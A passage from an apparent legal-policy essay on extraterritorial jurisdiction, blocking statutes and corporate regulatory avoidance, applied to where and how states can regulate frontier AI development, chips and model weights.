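In 2021 the Second Circuit then examined the Chinese rules itself and again dismissed the case, by two votes to one (FindLaw, *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation*). To export vitamin C, a company needed a stamp on its contract, which it could get if the price was at least $3.35 a kilogram. The manufacturers had tried to agree on much higher prices, at one point $9.20. The majority read the rules as requiring the manufacturers to coordinate market prices as well as respect the minimum. It relied on what Chinese law required on its face rather than on how severely China would have punished a company for disobeying.

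The dissenting judge thought the companies could have obeyed both laws by leaving the industry committee that set prices, as its charter allowed, or by setting their own prices above the minimum. An executive had testified that nobody outside his company ordered it to charge more than $3.35.

The majority found a true conflict and then weighed the other factors. The companies and their conduct were Chinese, and the Chinese government had objected strongly. The State Department had taken no position, and the Justice Department hadn't prosecuted. The harm to Americans was foreseeable, but the majority didn't think that was enough. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

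The dissent seems right about the facts. *Throwback Thursday* also argues that the majority misread *Hartford Fire* and should have required proof of compulsion, including a risk of severe sanctions and a good-faith effort to avoid the conflict. Even so, the American court deferred because a foreign government described its own rule as mandatory.

### The uranium cartel

Other governments had already tried blunter methods. In 1972 uranium producers from several countries formed a cartel, with support from governments including Canada's. They had a grievance because the United States had in effect closed its market to foreign uranium in the 1960s. Uranium prices rose from about $6 a pound to over $40 by 1976. Westinghouse, an American reactor builder, had promised utilities tens of millions of pounds of uranium at fixed prices without buying it first. It refused to deliver, then sued 29 producers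 in a Chicago court.

The claim against the foreign producers depended on the cartel's effects in America. Canada and Australia responded by making it illegal to give the American court documents about the cartel. In a related case in Virginia, utilities were suing Westinghouse for breaking its contracts. In 1978 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to make executives of the mining company Rio Tinto-Zinc give evidence in that case. Nine foreign producers didn't appear in the Chicago court, so the judge entered default judgments against them. In 1980 the Seventh Circuit upheld his decision to go ahead and ruled that he didn't have to weigh the *Timberlane* factors. It also rebuked the foreign governments that had filed briefs for the absent companies.

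Settlements ended the litigation in the early 1980s. The secrecy laws had kept evidence from the American court but had not stopped it from ruling against the companies that obeyed them.

### Britain's clawback

Britain passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act in 1980, largely in response to American antitrust suits. It is a blocking statute, a law that forbids or penalises compliance with a foreign state's law or orders. The Act lets ministers forbid people in Britain to hand over documents or to obey foreign trade measures that threaten British trading interests. It also bars British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages.

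The Act also has a clawback. If a British company's cartel costs an American buyer $10 million and an American court awards $30 million, the company can pay and then sue the buyer in Britain for the extra $20 million. The clawback is useful mainly if the buyer has assets that a British court can reach, and it isn't available to a company whose main place of business is in the United States.

One of the few tests of the clawback came almost forty years later. SAS Institute, an American software company, won about $26 million from World Programming, a British rival, and an American court tripled it to $79 million. In 2018 the English High Court refused to enforce the judgment, partly because of the 1980 Act. In 2020 an American appeals court upheld an order that stopped World Programming from licensing its software to new American customers until it paid, and another to protect SAS from the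 clawback. The Act helped World Programming shelter its assets in England, but the company still could not take on new American customers without paying.

### Skytrain

Freddie Laker's airline sold cheap flights between London and New York until it collapsed in February 1982. Its liquidator sued British Airways, Pan Am and others in Washington, alleging that they had conspired to destroy it with low fares and had helped to block its rescue. He sought more than $1 billion in tripled damages. The airlines flew to America and sold tickets there, so the case involved conduct and a market in America as well as effects there.

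British Airways and several other airlines asked the English courts to bar Laker Airways' liquidator from suing them in America. The judge hearing the liquidator's case in Washington then ordered the remaining airlines not to seek the same protection. A federal appeals court upheld his order in *Laker v. Sabena* in 1984. It refused to balance the two countries' interests because it saw no neutral way for a judge to do so.

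The British government used the 1980 Act to forbid British airlines to cooperate with the American case. The Court of Appeal in London concluded that a fair trial was now impossible and ordered Laker's liquidator to drop his claims against the airlines. The House of Lords lifted that order in July 1984. Laker's claim existed only under American law, so no English court could have heard it.

In November 1984, while Britain was preparing to privatise British Airways, President Reagan ended a criminal investigation of the airlines for reasons of foreign policy. Britain had stopped the investigation through diplomacy, but it couldn't stop the private suit, which the airlines settled in 1985 for roughly $50 million.

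### The Soviet gas pipeline

In the 1982 pipeline dispute, the United States based its claim to jurisdiction on American ownership and technology. After Poland declared martial law, Reagan banned American exports for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment with American technology under licence. Some of these companies had signed their contracts months earlier.

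European governments ordered or urged their companies to deliver. Britain used its 1980 Act against the ban, and France requisitioned the services of a subsidiary of the Texas company Dresser Industries to make the subsidiary ship compressors. A Dutch court ordered the American-owned company Sensor to honour a contract for the pipeline. The court treated Sensor as Dutch because it was incorporated under Dutch law and had its seat in the Netherlands. It also found no direct and illegal effect in the United States that could justify the ban.

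Washington punished several companies by cutting off some American exports to them, but lifted the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them. The allies were united, including Margaret Thatcher's government, which was usually close to Reagan's. They could also give orders to the factories. French officials could make Dresser's managers in France ship the compressors, whereas the American government could only threaten the company's supplies and its parent.

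### Two mergers

Merger disputes have usually gone the other way, with American companies yielding to Europe. In 1997 the American authorities cleared Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas, another American aircraft maker, but the European Commission threatened to block it. Both companies made their aircraft in the United States, but their sales exceeded the turnover thresholds for EU merger review. The Clinton administration warned of trade retaliation. Boeing then agreed, among other things, not to enforce contracts that made it the sole supplier of new aircraft to three American airlines, and the Commission approved the deal.

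Four years later the Justice Department cleared General Electric's purchase of Honeywell with limited conditions. The Commission prohibited it in July 2001, fearing that the combined company would dominate markets for jet engines and aircraft electronics. American politicians protested, but the companies gave up the deal. In 2005 an EU court rejected much of the Commission's reasoning but upheld the ban on other grounds.

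Neither dispute was a true conflict, because American law permitted the mergers without requiring them. When one state allows something and another forbids it, a company can obey both by not doing it, so the stricter state tends to win if the company needs its market. There are still limits to what that state can demand. Boeing's merger went ahead, and the Commission had reason to take the threat of a trade war seriously.

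### Europe's blocking statute

In 1996 Congress passed two laws aimed at foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran or Libya. A European company could face penalties even if it had done nothing in the United States. Washington had this power because the company needed American customers, banks and visas.

The EU responded with its Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex. The statute also bars European courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue for losses caused by them. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests. The EU also complained to the World Trade Organization. By 1998 the United States had agreed to waive some of the sanctions, and it kept suspending lawsuits over confiscated Cuban property until 2019. It is hard to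 tell how much of this came from the Blocking Statute and how much from the trade complaint.

The statute had a harder test in 2018, when President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions. The EU added those sanctions to the annex. Telekom Deutschland, a German phone company, nevertheless ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, days after the sanctions on the bank returned. Telekom Deutschland's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

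In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban on compliance applies even if no American official has ordered a company to do anything. A company may normally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions, it has to prove it had another reason. If it can't, a national court can cancel the termination, unless this would cause the company disproportionate losses. The court should also consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission to comply.

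This made the Blocking Statute easier for customers to use, but it also gave the largest companies an argument for escaping it, because a company with more business in America can claim that it risks a greater loss.

### China's rules

China's Ministry of Commerce issued blocking rules in January 2021 but did not use them for five years. In June 2021, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law let Chinese companies sue anyone who harmed them by carrying out discriminatory foreign sanctions.

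China issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, forbidding compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries that the United States accuses of buying Iranian oil. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order binds Chinese companies, foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreign nationals in China. A foreign bank's subsidiary in Shanghai could therefore face penalties from China for refusing to deal with one of the refineries and from the United States for dealing with it. Fortune (2026) describes some ways to avoid these penalties. Banks can make payments in yuan, which American officials find harder to see, and companies can apply for an exemption if obeying the order would cause exceptional hardship.

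Neither government has clearly given way. In May, Trump reportedly said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the refineries. But in June, analysts quoted in Ma's *Will a US-Iran deal ease pressure on China’s sanctions-hit firms?* (2026) warned that easing sanctions on Iran would not automatically free Chinese companies. In August, the United States was still accusing Hengli, one of the five refineries, of importing Iranian crude, which Hengli denies, according to Hindustan Times' *This sprawling Chinese refinery is bankrolling Tehran* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US Sanctions China, Hong Kong Firms In Fresh Iran Crackdown* reports that new US sanctions on dozens of people and companies spared the major Chinese banks to avoid a wider confrontation.

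China's April 2026 regulations go well beyond sanctions, covering foreign measures that, in China's view, violate international law and harm its interests or its citizens (Xinhua, *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction*, 2026). Officials deciding whether a measure qualifies must consider whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct. The law firm Reed Smith describes a "Malicious Entity List" for foreigners who promote or help carry out such measures. China can freeze their assets, refuse them entry or forbid people in China to give them data. The European Chamber of Commerce in China complained of the rules' "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", the South China Morning Post reported. At the same time, CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) notes that the regulations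 expressly affirm China's own extraterritorial jurisdiction for the first time.

China used them within weeks. The European Commission was investigating whether subsidies to Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, distorted the EU market, and had reportedly demanded extensive information from Chinese banks. On 15 May China forbade everyone in the country to help with the investigation. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) notes that the investigation involved no sanctions and that no final decision against Nuctech was publicly known.

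The order is the closest precedent for a dispute over AI. If the Commission demanded records from a Chinese developer under the AI Act, China could forbid the developer to send them. The developer would then face a true conflict over the records, though it could still leave the European market.

### What judges and companies do

American judges have mostly refused to let foreign blocking statutes limit what evidence they can demand. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), two French aircraft companies sued over a plane crash in Iowa argued that a French blocking statute barred them from handing over documents. The Supreme Court held that such a statute doesn't take away an American court's power to order a party before it to produce evidence, although judges should take foreign interests into account. In a 2015 article, the lawyer Geoffrey Sant found that American courts were increasingly ordering people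 to break foreign law.

Judges are more willing to order companies to hand over documents despite a foreign blocking law when they doubt that anyone will be punished for complying. France passed its blocking law in 1980, and the best-known conviction came only in 2007, when a lawyer was fined €10,000. A company that risks losing a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions would gladly pay that. The vitamin C defendants relied on a rule about how they ran their business, which China had adopted before anyone sued, and they did better than most companies that have relied on laws against handing over documents.

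The fullest evidence of how companies respond to blocking laws comes from Iran. The oil company Total and the shipping company Maersk both withdrew after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, despite the Blocking Statute. EU imports from Iran fell by more than 90% between 2018 and 2019. The statute might have kept trade from falling further, but it didn't persuade most large companies to stay. Total had said that American banks were involved in about 90% of its financing, and losing that financing was a far greater risk than any European penalty.

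A blocking statute can still work when a government enforces it and the other state has an easy way to back down. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about a hundred Cuban customers because an American investment fund was buying the bank. Austria began proceedings under the Blocking Statute. The United States then granted an exemption, and BAWAG restored the accounts.

China is testing whether private lawsuits can raise the cost of obeying foreign sanctions. Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, has sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million that the banks froze or handed over under American sanctions. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai have accepted the cases. If Haiyue wins, it can collect from the subsidiaries' assets in China, so the banks would have to weigh that loss against the American penalties for violating sanctions.

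Economic retaliation has produced quicker results. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The Dutch claim to jurisdiction was about as strong as such a claim can be, since Nexperia was a Dutch company based in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories within days, which alarmed European carmakers. In November the Dutch minister suspended the order, citing progress in talks with China. Wingtech didn't sue under China's sanctions law until the following May.

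## How companies escape each kind of rule

A company can escape a foreign rule without a government's help, either by arranging its business so that the rule no longer applies or by breaking the rule and hoping that nobody finds out. Lawyers call the lawful course avoidance and the unlawful one evasion. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study "avoision", their term for conduct that falls between the two. It follows the letter of a law but goes against its purpose, and it saves the company money.

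Suppose state F in the running example has copied the EU's AI Act. The developer avoids the law if it stops selling in F, and evades it if it tells F's regulator that it has left but keeps selling there under false names. As an example of the grey zone, Yew and colleagues imagine a company whose staff outside the EU read a model's output and then send European customers a decision that is formally the staff's own. The company could argue that nobody in the EU used the model's output. But people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, so the customers would face much the same risk as before.

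Yew and colleagues sort these manoeuvres by what the company is trying to get out of:

- A company may try to leave the Act's scope altogether, as with the staff abroad. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified.
- It may claim an exemption, for example by presenting commercial work as research. Japan used a research exemption in whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.
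- It may accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties, for example by keeping a model just under a compute threshold. Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that it would count as a light truck, which faced easier environmental rules.

These ways of escaping the rules are mostly predictions based on other industries, since in 2025 there was little evidence of how companies were responding to the AI Act. Courts may also reject companies' arguments that a rule doesn't cover them. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't cover its face recognition because the work happened on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photos and uploaded them from Illinois.

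### Shares that came back

Companies have been using borders this way for longer in finance. American law generally requires a company to register new shares with the SEC, and disclose a good deal about itself, before selling them to the public. In 1990 the SEC adopted Regulation S, which exempts shares sold abroad. It reasoned that foreign law should protect investors in foreign markets. An American company that already filed reports with the SEC could use the exemption if the sale took place offshore, nobody marketed the shares in the United States, and the company and its distributors sold none of them to Americans for 40 days.

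Suppose a small company's shares trade at $10 in New York. It sells a million new shares to a foreign fund at $7, and after 40 days the fund sells them in New York. The company has raised $7 million, the fund has made up to $3 million, and Americans own a million shares that nobody registered. Some buyers avoided the risk of the price falling during the 40 days by betting against the shares in the United States as soon as they had bought them.

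Regulation S already denied its exemption to any "plan or scheme to evade" registration, even one that technically complied with the rules, according to the SEC's February 1997 proposal, *Offshore Offers and Sales*. The SEC also published a warning in 1995, but the abuses continued, probably because it had to prove a scheme in each case. The SEC's final rule, *Offshore Offers and Sales* (1998), lists thirteen enforcement cases from 1992 to 1997.

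The SEC's 1998 fix applied to shares of American companies. It extended the 40-day period to a year and made buyers agree to limits on hedging. It also classed the shares as "restricted", a status that reselling them abroad no longer removed. The SEC left foreign companies out because it had found no abuse by them.

The new restriction still applied when the shares were resold, whereas the old one had depended mainly on where the company first sold them. An AI law could similarly require a developer to bind its resellers, and their customers, to keep a model out of F. This might work for hosted models, because the developer can cut off a reseller's access. It would work badly for downloaded weights. A company can print a warning on a share certificate and refuse to record a forbidden transfer, but nobody keeps a register of who holds copies of the weights.

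### The exchange that said it had left

Binance, which argued in *Williams v. Binance* that its trades took place outside the United States, went well beyond the grey zone. In 2019 it announced that it would block American customers and launched a separate exchange for them. But its executives planned to help their most valuable American customers open accounts in the names of offshore entities, according to the Justice Department's account in the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). Employees also phoned these customers and encouraged them to provide information suggesting they were outside the United States.

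In March 2023 the American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, accused Binance of telling staff and customers to evade the company's own controls. Fortune (2023) concluded from the allegations that Binance was operating mostly beyond the reach of American regulators. Eight months later Binance pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering, registration and sanctions laws. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept an independent monitor for three years. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, who had told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", also pleaded guilty and resigned. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025 (Weiss, 2025).

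Binance's offshore structure didn't protect it because the American rules depended on whom it served, and it needed its large American customers to keep its markets liquid. Still, the structure lasted for years. Binance made over $1.6 billion in profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022, about 37% of its $4.3 billion penalty. A company that cared only about money and thought its chance of being caught was below 37% would have expected to profit by doing the same.

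An AI developer could likewise announce that it had left F but keep serving its biggest customers there through their foreign subsidiaries. To catch it, F's regulator would need payment and login records, which it could demand from the customers if not from the developer.

### Building or renting elsewhere

A company can escape a compute-location rule by using computers in another country. Moving a working cluster is expensive, largely because the chips stand idle during the move. Spread over five years, the $36 billion cost of Colossus 2 comes to about $20 million a day, so six months of downtime would waste roughly $3.6 billion, on top of the cost of a new building. Six months would be fast, since large data centres usually take a year or more to build. The chips might also need an export licence.

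But a developer rarely has to move a cluster. If record cluster sizes keep doubling every seven months, today's largest cluster will have an eighth of the capacity of the largest one 21 months from now. A developer that dislikes B's law can keep using its old cluster there and build the next one in D. It could also split a training run between sites in several states.

Renting computers abroad is a quick way around rules based on where computers are. Early in 2025 CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cited projections that Malaysia's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there, more than three times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. Renting in Malaysia gets around American limits on the chips ByteDance can buy for use in China. The Remote Access Security Act would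 let Washington close this gap. The leases don't show how much of the capacity ByteDance uses for training.

Long before the current AI boom, Google chose to scan books for Google Books in the United States because it could defend the copying there as fair use, and the defence succeeded. Europeans could use the service, but Google avoided liability under EU copyright law because it made no scans in the EU. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold compare the scanning to training a model and think the AI Act's uncertain copyright rules give developers a similar reason to train outside the EU.

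A company may not need to leave if the host state is lenient. Mississippi's environmental regulator first classed xAI's gas turbines as "temporary mobile engines", which exempted them from standard permits, according to Tech Policy Press. The civil rights group NAACP and an environmental law centre have sued over the turbines under the federal Clean Air Act. A host state that wants to keep a data centre has a similar reason to interpret its AI rules leniently.

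### Leaving a market

Developers can escape a market-placement rule by staying out of the market. In 2024, Meta and Apple both withheld AI products from Europe. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. Apple blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, so its decision is weak evidence of how companies respond to AI rules. Both companies brought AI products to Europe in 2025.

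Meta also excluded Europe by licence. Its terms for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies based mainly there. The exclusion didn't apply to people using a product that somebody else had built on the models, so an American company could put Llama in an app and sell the app in Paris. Because the licence allowed this, the exclusion might not have been enough for Meta to escape a provider's duties under the European Commission's later guidelines.

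A real withdrawal, unlike the one Binance announced, is lawful. A regulator may count it as a success because consumers in F no longer get a product that breaks F's rules. But it does little to protect the hospital in F, which the user in E can still attack.

An effects rule would cover that attack, and the developer can't escape it by moving its computers or its sales. It can only make the rule hard to enforce by keeping its staff and money out of F. A developer that never planned to do business in F loses nothing by doing this, but one that earns a tenth of its revenue there would have to give that revenue up.

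### Smuggled chips

Chip controls have led to large-scale evasion. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in a case involving at least $2.5 billion of servers. The defendants allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). A broker has since pleaded guilty, but the company's co-founder denies the charges (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

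In October federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling AI servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors say the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, and the owner faces up to 20 years in prison (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

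The two cases together involve about $2.8 billion of equipment. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At about $25,000 per H100, the price implied by CSIS's figures, those chips would have been worth $16.5 billion, nearly six times as much. The comparison is rough because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, so the true value was probably lower, and because the October case may include shipments after 2025. It still suggests that these two prosecutions account for a minority of the trade.

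EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) identifies recurring features in five prosecutions, including companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. The Commerce Department has responded by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for businesses headquartered in the United States.

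That exception may create another way out, because Chinese-owned companies based in the United States could qualify if the department looks only at where a company has its headquarters. A CBS News investigation found that such companies had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Any person-based rule has this weakness, because a company can set up a subsidiary or move its registration much more easily than it can move a data centre. The usual remedy is to look at who owns and controls the company.

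### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, all of these rules become harder to apply. The copies run on computers in many states, people in F can download the model even if F bans it from its market, and the developer's home state can punish the developer but can't recall the file. Even controls on chips become less effective, because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one.

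The law sometimes encourages companies to publish model weights. Because the AI Diffusion Rule covered only unpublished weights, CSIS called open release an "escape hatch" for countries that resented the controls. The AI Act exempts providers of open models from some duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Yew and colleagues warn that companies may claim this exemption while withholding documentation or attaching restrictive licences, so outsiders get little real use from the model.

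Publishing a model is costly for a developer that relies on subscriptions, because anyone can then offer the same model more cheaply. Companies that earn their money from advertising or hardware lose less, so they are the most likely to escape rules this way. A state that wants to prevent this has to impose its duties before the model is released.

### A repeated game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the contest between states and companies as a game with three steps:

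1. A state regulates conduct on its own territory, which is cheaper than policing conduct abroad.
2. Companies comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity elsewhere while still serving customers in the state.
3. The state tolerates this or extends its law to conduct abroad, and the companies choose again.

(Lancieri and colleagues call the move abroad in the second step "evasion", although it is often lawful.)

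The CLOUD Act followed this pattern, as did antitrust law when it began to apply based on where effects are felt. For a single state, the game can end with no regulation, with compliance, with some companies complying while others escape, or with companies leaving the market.

A sensible company would therefore move only if complying would cost more than the move plus the expected cost of the state's response. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. Nobody would relocate a $36 billion cluster to save that. But a rule that kept the same cluster idle for 60 days would cost about $1.2 billion. That is still less than the cost of moving the cluster, but it could easily lead the developer to build the next one elsewhere. The rules most likely to drive companies away are therefore those that would significantly slow them down.

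States don't always take the third step, because the result also depends on what other states do. If several states extend conflicting rules abroad, companies have to make a different product for each market or leave some markets. Some states also profit by attracting companies with lighter rules, as Ireland did with low taxes. Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to remain fragmented, with occasional cooperation between states that have similar interests.

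### Would strict rules drive developers away?

Technology companies often warn that they would relocate to escape strict rules. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, by the industry group ACT | The App Association, predicts that "capital and talent will migrate" if the United States copies European rules. The United Nations University also says that fragmented AI governance encourages companies to exploit differences between countries' rules.

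Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that investment flows toward regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental law, including a review that found regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is useful evidence against predictions that companies will leave en masse, but regulated markets also tend to be rich, which attracts investment whatever the rules are. And because an AI company can rent computers in Malaysia over the internet, evidence from industries like steel may understate how easily it can escape regulation.

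Companies' behaviour supports Abiri up to a point. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said it might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. It stayed, and has since had to answer the Commission's questions under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their headquarters in San Francisco after California's SB 53 took effect. Lancieri and colleagues find that escape is "relatively rare" even among companies with digital products, partly because companies know governments can extend their laws.

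But SB 53 is a fairly mild law, and threats to leave can weaken a law before it passes. Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies cited the race for innovation when they pressed California's governor to veto a stricter AI bill in 2024. In a shorter article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggest that the Trump administration's deregulation may attract companies to the United States from places with stricter rules.

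The risk that developers will move abroad to escape regulation is probably overstated for a large market such as the EU, whose rules still apply to them for as long as they want European customers. The risk is much more serious for a small state that hosts computing clusters and regulates developers by where those clusters are. If a developer builds its next cluster elsewhere and sells little in that state, the state has almost nothing left to regulate.

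| Hook or control | Way out | Cost to the company | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-location | build or rent elsewhere | billions to move a cluster, much less to put the next one elsewhere | common rules among host states; market rules that cover training abroad |
| Market-placement | withhold the product or exclude the region | lost sales | an effects rule for harm that still reaches the state |
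| Market-placement | pretend to have left (unlawful) | fines, prosecution | checks on payment and login records |
| Effects | keep staff and assets out of the state | lost business there | help from the home state; private lawsuits abroad |
| Person-based | use a foreign subsidiary or move the registration | legal and tax costs | rules based on ownership and control |
| Controls on chips | rent chips abroad | rent, dependence on a foreign host | licences for remote access |
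| Controls on chips | smuggle them (unlawful) | higher prices, prison | inspections; licences for transit countries |
| All of these | publish the weights | lost subscription income | duties that apply before release |

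## Which approach better constrains dangerous capabilities

A rule constrains a dangerous capability if it makes a developer test, guard or hold back a model before anyone gets hurt. Regulating where the computers are can do this only if dangerous capabilities still need large clusters, and if the host state can tell what a model is able to do and is willing to step in. The case for relying on the state that feels the effects has different premises:

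1. The state that would suffer the harm has the best reason to prevent it.
2. Its claim doesn't depend on where the developer built the model.
3. Fear of punishment makes developers careful beforehand.

A state's basis for regulating AI does not determine when it must act. States that host the computers usually act before harm occurs, and states that rely on effects usually act after it, but neither has to. A state that relies on effects could require safety tests because it predicts harm, much as competition authorities review mergers. A host state could let developers do as they like and leave victims to sue.

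### How long a capability stays expensive

Large clusters matter most when a capability is new, because the cost of matching it then falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. At the average rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two. The price falls fastest at first, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

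These are the costs of running models, so they don't show how small a cluster could now train one. But someone can misuse a capability just by running a model that has it. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Those benchmarks don't measure dangerous skills, for which the lag could be longer or shorter.

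Suppose B stops the developer from releasing a model that can write code to shut down hospitals. If the trend holds, people elsewhere may be able to run an equally capable open model at home about a year later, unless other states prevent its publication. Hospitals could use that year to fix their software, perhaps with help from the restricted model. A year's delay would probably help less against biological weapons, because there is no quick equivalent of a software update.

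Developers can produce some capabilities without a large training run. *Beyond Training* mentions fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and adding "scaffolding", software that gives a model tools and a memory for long tasks. A company can also distil a small model from a stronger one's answers. A company in D that did this with 10²⁴ operations would use one three-hundredth of the computation that went into the developer's model in B. The copy wouldn't have all the original's abilities, but it might have the dangerous one, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover it.

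Compute-location rules can still limit the problem posed by gains from inference, because a model that reasons for longer needs more chips while it runs, and an attacker who wants ten thousand agents working at once probably needs a data centre. This gives more power to D, where the model runs, and less to B. But the data centre can be smaller each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

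*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that if larger training runs stopped producing better models, many more companies would probably reach the frontier, and regulators could no longer rely on a general sense of which models matter. For now, the largest computing clusters keep growing, and a new dangerous capability will probably appear first at one of a few large sites. The state hosting that site has a good chance of catching the capability early but is unlikely to contain it for long.

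### What the host knows and what it wants

A host state can measure how much computation a training run uses, but it has to test the model to learn its capabilities. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. It recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight, then adding detailed rules as regulators learn more. This could work in a host state with a capable agency, but a small host state might have nobody who could interpret the test results.

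The host may also lack a reason to act. Suppose that stopping the run would cost B $100 million in lost business and prevent $5 billion of expected harm worldwide, of which $50 million would fall on B. Stopping it would leave B $50 million worse off, even though the world would gain a great deal. A large host has a stronger incentive. If the United States hosted the same run and a quarter of the harm would fall there, stopping it would spare the country $1.25 billion in expected harm.

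The US government has other reasons to be lenient, such as wanting American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Mississippi, as a host, accommodated xAI in a small way by classifying its gas turbines generously. No government is publicly known to have halted a frontier training run for safety reasons, so the assumption that hosts will act is untested.

### A motive without much reach

State F has a motive to prevent an attack on its own hospital, but that motive weakens when the harm is spread across many states. If an attack costs each of fifty states $100 million, every state may hope another will pay for the investigation and lawsuit. If all fifty sue, they compete for the same assets.

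F also has to show which model helped the attacker. The developer may have records of what its customers asked a hosted model, but F would need the developer's cooperation or another state's help to get them. If the attacker ran downloaded weights on a private computer, there may be no records.

The economist Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, which he published as a journal article in 1984, shows how such obstacles weaken deterrence. Suppose a party could cause harm *h*, has assets *y*, and faces a probability *q* that its victims sue if the harm occurs. It then expects an accident to cost it only

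*q* × min(*h*, *y*),

and it takes only as much care as it would if that were the full harm. A safety standard set in advance doesn't have this weakness. But the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard for everybody, which is too strict for some and too lax for others.

In Shavell's numerical example, parties could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. If a party spends *x* dollars on care, the probability of an accident is e^(−*x*/10). The most dangerous party would behave differently under each system:

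| System | Spending on care | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal level of care | $92 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best uniform standard | $86 | 1 in 5,500 |
| Liability alone, with $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of a lawsuit | $80 | 1 in 3,000 |

With liability this weak, Shavell finds that regulation alone is best for the whole group and adding liability changes nothing. If assets are $80,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 90%, liability works better than regulation alone, and the best policy combines the two. The standard can then fall to $70, because the threat of lawsuits makes most parties exceed it. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts get involved only after somebody is hurt.

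Borders lower both *y* and *q* for a state that regulates by where effects are felt. For F, *y* includes only the developer's assets that F can reach, and *q* must include the chances of identifying the developer, winning the case and collecting the money.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives figures that show how much this could matter. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three levels of safety measures for a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. The table adds the cost of the measures to the expected loss, assuming the developer always has to pay up to the limit. The last column is for a developer with only $500 million that F can reach.

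| Safety measures | Chance of the harm | Total cost to everyone | Cost to the developer if it can lose $5 billion | Cost to the developer if it can lose $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million | $10 million |
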